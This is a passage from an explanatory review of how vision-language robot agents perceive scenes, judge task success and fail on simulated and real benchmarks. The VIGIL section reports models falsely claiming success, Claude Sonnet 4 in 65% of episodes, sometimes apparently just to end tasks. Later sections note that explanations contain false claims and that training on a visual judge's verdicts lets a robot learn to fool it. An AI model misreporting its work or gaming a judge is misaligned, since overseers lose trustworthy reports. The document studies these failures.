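A more accurate VLM did not make the robot controller more robust to objects swapping places. On 20 questions about one of the scenes, the VLM inside the trained π0.5 got three right and Qwen3-VL-4B got 19. But after the objects in that scene were swapped, the intent score of the controller Guo and colleagues built around Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 67.9 to 6.3, while π0.5's fell from 93.6 to 75.7. The two controllers differ in more than their VLMs, including how much robot data they were trained on beforehand, so the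 comparison doesn't isolate the VLM's contribution. It does show that seeing the scene correctly is not enough if training never links what the VLM sees to how the arm moves.

The training data may be the real cause. All the demonstrations came from six layouts, with shifts of only a centimetre or two, so memorising positions was an easy way to succeed. More varied phrasing helped a little. Training with five versions of each instruction instead of one raised π0.5's intent score on changed layouts with new wording from 41.5 to 53.0 on one scene. Guo and colleagues did not train on more varied layouts, so their results leave open whether such systems can learn to follow instructions.

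### Simulated changes and real ones

A generated glare patch or a simulated red cube may affect a model differently from a real one, so these experiments could make a model look worse or better than it is. Image editors can leave traces that confuse a model more than real glare would, and Wu and colleagues accept that edited images can't fully replace natural ones. Simulated tests can also be too easy. Liu and colleagues removed scenes where the object was hard to see, and they usually changed one factor at a time, while a real kitchen may combine a grey cup, a low camera and a dim lamp.

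Some of these findings depend more than others on simulated or edited images. Yeke and colleagues used real images, so the tendency to accept impossible instructions is not a product of simulation. Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes 4,587 images from existing datasets and new photographs, but there are no undisturbed versions to compare them with, so the measured drops come entirely from edited images. Liu and colleagues leave the comparison with real robots to future work. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tests instruction following on a real robot arm, with six tabletop tasks that depend on descriptions such as size, order and position. It defines "left" and "right" from the robot's perspective, so a policy can't fail merely by choosing another reference frame.

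Guo and colleagues ran the only physical replication among these experiments, and it was small. A real robot running π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The drop is in the same direction as in simulation, and it is too large to attribute to chance if the attempts are independent. But the two sets of instructions had different mixes of picking up and stacking. With the training instructions, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at picking up and only 6 of 20 at stacking, so a harder mix in the new instructions could account for part of the drop. Four of the six successes with new instructions came from one instruction, "pick up the blue cube".

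## Complete tasks in simulation and the causes assigned to failure

Changing one colour or phrase at a time shows what an agent depends on, but a household task has dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can make it fail. Researchers who test complete tasks therefore log every image, action and position, then assign a cause to each failed episode (one attempt at a task). A simulator helps because it records where every object really was, but researchers still have to infer the cause.

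### Finding, reaching and sitting

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs in a simulation where loss of balance cannot cause failure. A VLM controls a human-shaped body in 1,218 episodes across 41 houses. In each, it has to find an object such as a couch, walk up to it and sit on it. For every half-second of movement, the VLM receives the view from the body's camera and a text record of its recent steps. It describes what is in view, states its current aim and picks one of eight skills with a number, such as turning by 30 degrees or sitting at a height of half a metre. Other software generates the movement. Walls block the body and its legs can knock furniture over, but it never falls. Walking covers 97% of the distance the VLM specifies, so most failures come from the VLM's choice of skills or its reading of the scene.

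Some choices first go through a verifier, a short, separate prompt about the current image. For example, if the VLM chooses to stop, the prompt asks whether the body has arrived. If the answer is no, the verifier substitutes another skill.

An episode counts as "found" if the target covers at least 100 pixels of the 512 by 512 image and the model reports seeing it. It counts as "reached" if the model stops with the body within 20 cm of the target, and as "sat" if the hips touch the seat. Only beds, couches and toilets count for sitting, so the "sat" percentages are out of 597 episodes. The table gives results from August 2026 for seven of the nine models.

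| Model | Target came into view (%) | In view and reported (%) | Came within 20 cm (%) | Stopped within 20 cm (%) | Sat on target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 42.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.7 | 58.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 55.1 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8 | 51.0 | 34.8 | 20.9 | 0.2 |
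| Claude-4.8 | 55.7 | 32.6 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.1 | 46.8 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Of 100 typical episodes, Gemini-3.1 never got the target into view in 30, failed to report a visible target in 5, and found the target but didn't reach it in about 22. GPT-5.5 often failed at a different step, stopping at the target. It came within 20 cm of the target twice as often as it stopped there.

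### Fixed rules, human readers and model judges

Siyao and colleagues assigned causes with software that replays each failed episode and tries a fixed list of rules in order. The first rule that fits supplies the label. If the agent gets stuck against a coffee table for nine steps and then stops 60 cm short of the couch, the label is a distance error, because the rule for stopping too far away comes before the rule for getting stuck. Under EmbodiedLab's rule, which selects the first decisive mistake, the cause might instead be getting stuck against the coffee table.

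Fixed rules take little effort to apply and give everyone the same labels from the same logs, but those labels can still be wrong. The thresholds are arbitrary, since eight steps with almost no movement count as stuck and seven don't. The last rule for finding failures, "ineffective exploration", takes every case that the earlier rules missed, so its share includes failures that have no rule of their own. The label "unaware jammed" implies that the VLM didn't notice the obstacle, but the rule checks only that the body kept trying to move and didn't get anywhere. That would also happen if the VLM noticed the obstacle and decided to push through. Siyao and colleagues used no human annotation, so the labels were not checked against human judgment.

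Human readers can spot from the model's written reasoning that, for example, it mistook an armchair for a couch. They work slowly, so samples are small. In EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues sorted only 50 or 60 failed episodes for each kind of task. With around 55 cases, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Readers can also be swayed by what they know about the system, as in ESCA's hand-labelled navigation tests.

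The other option is to give the log to a language model and ask for the cause. A model judge can handle thousands of episodes and use free text, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. If both mistake the armchair for a couch, the judge will miss that error and attribute the failure to the plan. Giving the judge the simulator's record of the scene as well as the agent's images would remove much of this problem.

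Whichever method researchers use, they can test it by having people label a sample and comparing. Raw agreement flatters a method when a few causes dominate, so the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person agree on the cause of 70% of failures, and each blames planning for 60% and perception for 40%. Two labellers assigning causes at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is then only (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38.

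### The causes in HumanCLAW

The nine models made 10,962 attempts in total. They found the target in 5,473, which leaves 5,489 failures to find it. The rules gave these causes, in percentages of the failures at each stage:

| Finding (5,489 failures) | Reaching (3,706 failures) | Sitting (513 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exploration, 38 | Stopped too far away, 30 | Sat where there was no seat, 58 |
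| Target in view but never reported, 23 | Arrived but kept going, 20 | Never tried to sit, 19 |
| Moved about in a small area, 12 | Turned away and lost the target, 16 | Sat on the wrong thing, 14 |
| Came near but never looked at it, 10 | Stuck against an obstacle, 14 | Sat down, then moved off the seat, 9 |
| Stuck against an obstacle, 9 | Moved freely but never got there, 10 | |
| Target too far from the start, 6 | Reported a target that had left the view, 9 | |
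| Turned back partway, 3 | | |

Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", a running estimate of where the body is and what it has just done, and that recognising the target is not the bottleneck. The conclusion about recognition fits Gemini-3.1, which reported 93% of the targets that came into view, but not Claude-4.8, which reported 59%. Some of the missed targets may have been too small to recognise, since 100 pixels is a patch only 10 pixels square.

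Some of the distance errors were small. Raising the stopping limit from 20 cm to 1 m would make about 540 more attempts succeed across the nine models, nearly half of the roughly 1,110 labelled as stopping too far away. The episode ends when the model reports arrival, so a model that stops 80 cm from a couch can't take another step, as a person would.

The sitting failures may also have begun earlier than their labels suggest. The test for reaching a target measures distance to its bounding box, the upright box that encloses the object. An L-shaped couch has empty floor inside its box, and a body behind the backrest can be 5 cm from the box with no seat in reach. A model in either position counts as having reached the couch, so if it then tries to sit and fails, the rules classify the error as a sitting failure.

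When Siyao and colleagues removed the verifier in a test of Gemma-4-31B on 100 episodes, finding fell only from 58% to 51%, but reaching fell from 27% to 2%, and sitting fell from 10 of 53 episodes to none. The average episode shrank from 78.5 steps to 47.5, which suggests that the model was often stopping too early. The verifier probably runs on the same model. If so, Gemma could often judge arrival correctly from a prompt containing little besides the current image, even after getting it wrong in the longer prompt. The image would then have contained enough information that the model failed to use. However, the ablation removed the checks on walking, stopping, climbing and turning together, so it doesn't show how much the check on stopping contributed.

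Gemma's reaching rate fell from 27% to 13% when the prompt included ten past views. Removing the written aim that carries over from step to step left the rate close to the original, at 30%, but no episode ended in sitting. Sitting takes several seconds of turning and backing up, and a model apparently can't complete that sequence when it chooses each half-second separately. Scores differed as much between versions of this one harness as between most of the models, so each score depends on both the model and the harness.

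### Testing the skills separately

HumanCLAW works backwards from failed tasks. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* comes at the problem from the other side with NativeEmbodied, a set of 1,085 simulated household tests that measures individual skills and whole tasks with the same models. The agent moves by naming a distance in metres or an angle in degrees. There are four skill tests:

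- Listing the visible objects, with their positions and what they rest on. An entry counts only if every part is right. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Centring the camera on an object that is already in view, by turning only.
- Walking to within a metre of a visible object.
- Planning a task while software handles the walking.

In one of the complete tasks, the agent searches for an object and finishes with the camera centred on it. In another, it moves an object to a new place. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

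| Model | Listing (F1) | Centring (%) | Walking (%) | Planning (%) | Whole task: search (%) | Whole task: move an object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 84.0 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 68.4 | 14.4 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.6 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 67.9 | 4.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.1 | 4.1 | 19.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

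Listing scores barely separate the models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.1 and never completed either of these whole tasks, while GPT-o3 scored 84.0 and completed more than a third of them. Centring scores are much more informative about search. If walking and centring were independent and nothing else could go wrong, GPT-o3 should succeed on 0.64 × 0.63 ≈ 41% of searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19% and Claude Opus 4 on 21%. GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fairly close, with 34.6% and 14.4%, but Claude Opus 4 succeeded on only 4.6%. It must have lost most of its searches in some other way, such as failing to find the object.

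The simulator carries out any turn the model specifies, so centring an object only tests whether the model can choose the right angle. The camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so an object 160 pixels to the right of centre needs a turn of arctan(160/320) ≈ 27 degrees. The model has to estimate the object's position in the image and do a little geometry, which would be easy for a model that could call a detector and run code.

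True scene descriptions made no significant difference, but the paper also tested other aids with one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software that aimed the camera at a visible object, or moved the agent straight to it, helped with searching. Planning the steps in advance helped with moving objects and with answering questions about a room. The paper concludes that planning and navigation limit the longer tasks. However, the aiming and movement aids also supplied the object's direction and distance, so the improvement is also evidence that the model was misjudging them.

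In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were better at listing and planning with their reasoning modes on, but worse at centring and walking.

### Mapping a building in an emergency

Both of these studies use tasks centered on one target. In the benchmark *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (EMRD; La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026), 11 models had to check a whole simulated building during an alarm and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The buildings are homes, offices, clinics and schools with four to six rooms each. The benchmark scores, in order, whether an object comes into view, enters the model's map, stays there and influences the choice, because information can be lost at each stage.

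The table gives results for the version in which an external program stores the map that the model writes.

| Model | Rooms entered (%) | Objects seen (%) | Seen objects in the final map (%) | Checkable reasons that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 | 57 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | 59 | 64 | 74 |
| Eight open models, average | 52 | 39 | 56 | 72 |

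Multiplying the middle columns gives a rough estimate of how much of the building reached the final map, which is 72% for Gemini 4 Argon, 44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 38% for GPT-6 Sol. Claude and GPT never saw most of what they missed because they stopped exploring too soon, which happened in 74% of episodes. When the models had to keep the map in their own context, Claude and GPT entered over 90% of the rooms, but Claude's final map held only 43% of the objects it had seen. These may not be the models' best scores, because La Malfa and colleagues turned reasoning off for Claude and GPT and set it to low for Gemini to save money.

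Measuring the stages separately shows that darkness and smoke cause different failures. With light at about the level of emergency lighting, the share of objects in clear view fell by 12 points for the three closed models, but the share of those that got into the map fell by 31. The models often failed to properly record objects that were in front of the camera. Dense smoke affected the earlier stage, reducing the share of objects seen by 39 points. HumanCLAW's finding that recognition is mostly intact comes from clearly lit houses and may not hold in dark ones.

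The choice of room has no single right answer, so La Malfa and colleagues counted a choice as good if no other room the agent had entered was at least as good on hazards, through traffic, access and space, and better on at least one of them. The closed models passed 64% of the time, and random choices among the same rooms would have passed 49%. The models' explanations were worse than their choices. Gemini 4 Argon explored and mapped better than any other model, yet 40% of the checkable claims in its explanations were false. The rule-based program that checked the claims agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 claims and never marked a false claim as true. The 94% is not corrected for chance, but this is a better check than HumanCLAW's labels have had.

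Room names also influenced the models' answers. La Malfa and colleagues repeated the final question with the names of two rooms swapped and the objects, doors and image unchanged. The closed models switched to the room that now had the chosen name in 22% of cases, compared with 5% when the prompt stayed the same. Only Gemini 4 Argon did not show this effect. The others sometimes gave more weight to a name such as "office" or "kitchen" than to what they had recorded in the room, similar to the language habits seen in tests with blue bananas.

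*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fire evacuation using only text. The model reads a description of what lies in each of four directions and picks one. Every model chose the exit when the prompt described only a fire. When the prompt also mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 runs and sent the user to a professor's office in 32. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 chose the exit every time. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single prompt, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that newer models can be less safe. It does show that a model can make a dangerous choice without misreading an image.

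The image tests by Han and colleagues are more relevant to perception. The models received five frames from a walk and had to say which way the camera turned. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 51% of the time and GPT-5 64%. Many models tended to answer "right" whatever the frames showed. When the turns were described in words ("turn left, go straight, make a U-turn"), Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the final direction in at least 98% of runs and GPT-5 in at least 82%. Although the tasks are not identical, the gap suggests that these models could track turns but had trouble recognizing them in images.

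### Does judging distance count as perception?

Whether perception is the main limit depends heavily on how it is defined. Siyao and colleagues mean recognising the target. For someone building a robot, perception also includes estimating how far away the couch is and where the robot itself stands, since robots use cameras, depth sensors and mapping software for this. HumanCLAW's causes of failure can be counted under either definition. The narrow one includes targets that the model failed to report or reported after they had left the view. The broad one adds stopping too far away, failing to stop on arrival, getting stuck without reacting, and putting the hips in the wrong place.

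| Stage | Failures | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 5,489 | 1,262 (23%) | 1,756 (32%) |
| Reaching | 3,706 | 334 (9%) | 2,705 (73%) |
| Sitting | 513 | 0 (0%) | 416 (81%) |
| All | 9,708 | 1,596 (16%) | 4,877 (50%) |

The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded, and they pool all nine models, so the weaker models count for more. Still, under the same labels, perception accounts for either a sixth or half of failures.

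There are good arguments that the broad count is too high. The body in HumanCLAW has no sense of touch and no reading of its own joints, so a model can learn about a collision only from the camera. Siyao and colleagues accept that the model may lack an input rather than an ability. Without the failures in which the body got stuck, the broad share drops to 40%. The verifier experiment also suggests that some arrival errors came from a long prompt, in which case better vision would not have helped. On the other hand, the broad count leaves out all failures from poor exploration, which make up about a fifth of the total. An agent that can't tell where it has already been will search badly, and telling where it has been depends partly on knowing its own position.

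The broad definition is more useful for deciding what to fix, because a depth camera and a contact sensor would address many of the failures that the narrow definition excludes. The broad definition also helps explain why correct lists of visible objects did little for agents in SCOPER, while the simulator's full record, with exact measurements, helped GPT-6 Astra a lot in RoboARC. The models often identify the objects in front of them but locate them much less reliably. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team similarly found that models fail at robot tasks that need stable spatial memory or self-localization.

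A cleaner test would repeat HumanCLAW with the true distance to the target in the prompt once the target is in view, and a signal whenever the body hits something. If the models then reached the target much more often, they had been misjudging distance and contact, but if the rate hardly changed, they had been choosing the wrong actions despite judging both correctly.

### The newest scores

HumanCLAW's models are already old. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, reports that the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks. The figure was 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

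The newest whole-task results are in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 25, 2026). The test, AA-Robotics-Sim, gives each model control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. The models write and run code. For each of ten tasks, they get five practice episodes, keep only the files they wrote, and are then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

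| Model | Score (0 to 100) | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Partial progress earns some credit, so the scores are higher than the success counts. GPT-6.2 Astra's 39 failed episodes averaged about 26 points.

In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, whereas the best model in HumanCLAW reached its target 42.4% of the time. The difference is probably due in part to newer models. But these models also had practice and notes from earlier attempts, and a model that writes code can calculate distances instead of estimating them visually. The two results therefore don't show how much models have improved at judging their own position from images.

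Success in this test is better evidence about perception than failure is. In the abacus task, the robot must add a given number to the one already on the abacus, and the details change from scene to scene. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a perfect score, which would be very hard to get without reading the beads correctly. The model also scored perfectly on fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, so it can locate at least some objects precisely enough to assemble them.

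The failures are harder to interpret. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A model might have misjudged where the rack was, or it might have located the rack correctly and dropped the dish. Clothes are also hard to hold and change shape when gripped, so a robot with perfect vision but poor manipulation would still score zero on laundry.

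## Recognising success and failure from camera images

After a robot lets go of a dish, it has to work out whether the dish is standing in the rack to decide whether to move on, try again or ask for help. The camera image usually contains the answer, so judging the outcome is a perception task, like finding the dish, and often a harder one. Images of a cup in a tub and a cup caught on the tub's rim may differ by only a few dozen pixels, as images of a clean mug and a dirty one do in AsgardBench.

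Misjudging outcomes can seriously harm an agent's performance. In HumanCLAW, Gemma-4-31B almost never reached its targets without the verifier that checked whether it had arrived. Researchers also need to judge outcomes afterwards, and many now use a VLM to grade the recordings.

### Finishing a task and knowing it

Most benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that never turned on the lamp and to one that turned it on and then wandered off until time ran out. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separate the two with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 simulated household episodes. The tasks range from clicking on a named object to finding something in another part of the house and moving it. The agent gets one camera image per step and a text record of its earlier turns, and no signal that an action worked. To finish, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail",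 "open" or "closed". Software then checks two things:

- World-state completion, W, is 1 if the goal holds when the episode ends.
- Benchmark success, B, is 1 if the goal holds and the agent has also submitted a report that matches it.

The table shows the percentage of each model's episodes that had each outcome, calculated from the counts that the paper published in May 2026. The first three columns add up to W, and the first column equals B.

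| Model | Done, right report | Done, wrong report | Done, no report | Not done, claimed success | Not done, other report | Not done, no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.8 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 16.5 | 0.9 | 35.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 37.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 1.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.7 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 30.2 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 65.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
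| InternVL3.5-38B | 17.4 | 2.4 | 20.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 51.6 |

Doubao and InternVL each completed about 40% of the tasks, but InternVL failed to report half of the ones it completed, mostly because it kept walking. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success in 65% of all episodes. Excluding tasks that ask only for an object's state, success claims were true about two-thirds of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a third for GPT-5.4 and a fifth for Claude.

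The models rarely reported their failures. Judging by their overall rates of false reports, Gemini and Claude correctly reported failure in fewer than 2% of the episodes they had not completed, and GPT-5.4 did so in at most 15%.

Poor perception does not explain all the false claims of success. Across ten models, between 65% and 88% of them came when the agent had made no progress, not even by getting closer to the target. Some models may report success simply to end the task. The tasks about an object's state test perception more cleanly, because the object is in view from the start and the agent only has to say whether, for example, a microwave is open or closed. When the object was still in view at the end, Gemini gave the right state 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%; guessing would give 50%. The answer format can still affect scores. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model trained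 for robots, scored zero because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed".

Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was too far away to touch or a path was blocked, but nothing about the goal. Gemini's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it recognised nearly all of the extra successes. Claude's W rose by 2.7 points and its B by only 0.9. Its rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but many of the episodes that had ended in false reports now ended with no report.

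VIGIL has limits as a measure of perception. Agents can't look back at earlier images, which makes changes harder to notice, and the paper tested none of the current leading models. Later work doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *EmbodiExp* (2026), which trains agents to learn from experience, uses VIGIL but reports only W.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A judge that looks for failures can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm about an attempt that succeeded, and a false negative is a failure that the judge lets through. What an alarm is worth depends on these error rates and also on how often the robot fails. If f is the share of attempts that fail, c the share of failures that the judge catches and a the share of successes that it wrongly flags, then

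share of alarms that are real = f·c / (f·c + (1 − f)·a)

Suppose robot B tries to put 1,000 cups in tubs, and its judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If half the attempts fail, the judge raises 400 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of alarms are real. If only 5% fail, it raises 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so only 30% are real. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, B should respond to an alarm by taking another look, because taking the cup out of the tub to try again would usually undo a success.

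The failure rate also distorts published scores. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes, and it labelled 58 of the 60 as failures. They therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes recognised, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

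### How well models judge recorded attempts

FailBench has 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 of which use real robots. Three-quarters of the failures happened by accident, and the rest were staged or made by altering data. In September 2026, the best of 13 models at telling success from failure was Gemini 3 Flash, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 75% and GPT-4o with 69%.

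Accuracy depended heavily on what the judge had to see. On one source with staged grasping and positioning errors, Gemma reached 95%. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg has gone all the way in, no model did better than 60%.

The models leaned towards "success" when the evidence was unclear. On 30 staged kitchen failures, Gemini 3 Flash missed 18 and Gemma missed 8. These counts are rough, since Gemini missed 13 of the same 30 in a second run. In one video, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In another case, the gripper seemed to hold some grapes in one camera view, while two other views showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and still answered "success". Models had the same trouble with conflicting views of stacked blocks.

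Navasardyan and colleagues also argue that more reasoning does not help, because Gemma's reasoning was longer when its answers were wrong than when they were right. This is weak evidence, since hard cases would produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes even if the reasoning helped.

Newer models do better on some recordings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared a judge trained for this task, also called RoboJev, with leading general models in October 2026. The judge received ten images of each attempt and, where available, a final image from other cameras, while the general models received four images.

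| Judge | One type of low-cost arm, 268 attempts (balanced accuracy, %) | Other labs' robots, 459 attempts (balanced accuracy, %) | Community videos with a clear outcome, 135 attempts (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2 | 78.2 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 | 94.1 |

The attempts in the first two columns come from collections that FailBench also uses. On FailBench's selection from the first, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71%, so GPT-6 Astra's 93.3% looks like real progress. On its selection from the second, Gemini scored 83%, more than any of the newer models. The two studies picked different attempts and showed the models different numbers of images, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, these results make it hard to argue that judging success is solved.

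Special training helps mainly on recordings like those in the training set. RoboJev beat the model it started from by seven points on the low-cost arm, but was about one point worse on other labs' robots. In FailBench, all five purpose-built detectors scored below the general models they came from, although the difference was tiny for two of them.

Google DeepMind's models for robots, which plan tasks and hand the movements to other software, treat success detection as a core skill. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe it as what lets a robot choose between retrying and moving on, and test it with one camera and with several. In July 2026 its successor moved from still images to video, to catch spills and slips that a final picture might not show. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report two related results:

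- Given a frame from a video, the model put the robot's progress in the right fifth of the task 57.4% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.
- Asked to find the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time and off by 0.96 seconds on average.

A one-second error in judging when a task is complete is harmless for a dish in a rack, but a machine that fills a 250 ml cup in five seconds pours another 50 ml in that time. Google DeepMind claims on its product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that the model "knows when a task is complete", which is much stronger than these figures support.

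### Looking again and admitting doubt

When a judge model can't tell whether a cup is in a tub, a closer view may help more than a better model. Navasardyan and colleagues tested closer views on recorded video. A model that didn't know the outcome first looked at four frames and drew a rectangle around the region needed to judge it. The judge then received only that region of the video. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%, with 223 wrong answers corrected and 160 correct answers made wrong. The gain was largest, at 10.7 points, on simulated scenes with a wide view and small objects. On assembly it was 2.3 points, which left the model at 59%. Cropping removes distractions, but it can't show contact that the camera didn't record.

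Zooming helped more with reading gauges and other instruments, where the image already contains the needed detail. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 succeeded 86% of the time, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure the needle's position. A robot can go further by moving its camera.

Whether a robot should take another look depends partly on how reliable its judge's estimates are. A judge is calibrated if attempts to which it gives an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups attempts into bands by stated probability, finds the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each band. If a judge gives a 90% chance of success to 100 attempts, of which 70 succeed, and a 20% chance to another 100, of which 20 succeed, the gaps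 are 0.20 and 0, and the error is 0.10.

RoboJev's error was 0.032 on the low-cost arm and 0.148 on other labs' robots, where it often gave successful attempts too low a probability. Suppose B loses 20 minutes if it leaves a cup behind, and checking the tub takes one minute. If the judge gives a 90% chance of success, skipping the check loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes on average, so B should check. If the true chance is 98%, skipping loses only 0.4 minutes on average, so the check wastes time. Chen adjusted the probabilities on validation recordings, but the adjustment evidently did not carry over to every new robot and camera. Anyone who uses such a judge on a new robot needs some labelled attempts from that robot.

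In 65 of the 200 community videos Chen collected, the person labelling them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The scores in the table leave those videos out. A judge that can only answer "success" or "failure" has to guess on them, and its answer doesn't show that it guessed. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests agents on questions about a scene, which they must either answer or abstain from and give their reason. Agents in VIGIL could report "fail" but almost never did, which suggests that offering the option to abstain is not enough.

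### When a benchmark relies on a visual judge

The simulated tests of whole tasks mostly avoid this problem, because the simulator records where the cup ended up. Recordings of real robots and videos generated by a model have no such record. Navasardyan and colleagues give the example of WorldGym, which checked GPT-4o against labelled recordings of a real robot, found a balanced accuracy of 89%, and then used it to grade generated videos. In FailBench, GPT-4o scored only 63% on simulated recordings of related robot controllers. A judge's accuracy on one kind of video is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

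Suppose a judge recognises a share s of successes and lets through a share u of failures as successes. A robot with a true success rate p then gets a measured rate of

m = p·s + (1 − p)·u

If a judge labels 90% of successful attempts (s) and 36% of failed attempts (u) as successes, its balanced accuracy is 77%, the same as that of FailBench's best model. With this judge, a robot that never succeeds has a measured success rate of 36%, one that succeeds half the time has 63%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has 68.4%. The judge shrinks the ten-point difference between the last two robots to 5.4 points, so telling them apart with the same confidence takes roughly three to four times as many attempts. The shrinkage factor is s − u, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On assembly tasks, where the best model reached 60%, a ten-point difference would shrink to two points.

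Ranking robots by a vision-language model's judgments of success assumes that the model's error rates are the same for every robot. Suppose robots X and Y both succeed half the time, but X fails by stopping just short of full insertion and Y fails by picking up the wrong object. If the model passes 90% of each robot's successes, but 60% of X's failures and only 10% of Y's, X scores 75% and Y scores 50%. Running more attempts would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

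The remedy is to have people label a random sample of each robot's attempts, estimate s and u from it, and solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (m − u) / (s − u)

With the first judge's figures, a measured 63% becomes (0.63 − 0.36) / 0.54 = 50%. The correction is only as good as the sample, and people mislabel attempts too. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of FailBench's attempts by hand and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label.

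The correction doesn't work when the judge's verdicts are used as rewards to train a robot. Training reinforces whatever the judge passes, so if the judge passes a gripper that closes just in front of the cup, the robot can learn to do that. As it does, u rises, and the estimate from the earlier sample no longer holds.

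## Robot teams that act together and report what they see

If a robot wrongly judges that a cup has landed in a tub, it will not try again. In a team, it also reports the cup as cleared, and a second robot marks the cup as done without having seen it. Tests that give every image to one model, such as *Ego to World* and *AirGroundBench*, don't measure this kind of failure because no robot has to act on another's description.

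### Errors that need two robots

A team can describe one object as two. Software usually reduces this problem by merging entries that lie close together. D-VLC, a system by Zhou and colleagues for two drones and a wheeled robot with an arm, does this with places worth exploring. At the table, no merging distance avoids both duplicates and false merges. B's 10-degree heading error shifts the cup by 12 cm, so a merging distance of 10 cm leaves two entries for one cup. A distance of 15 cm removes the duplicate but also merges two real cups that stand 10 cm apart.

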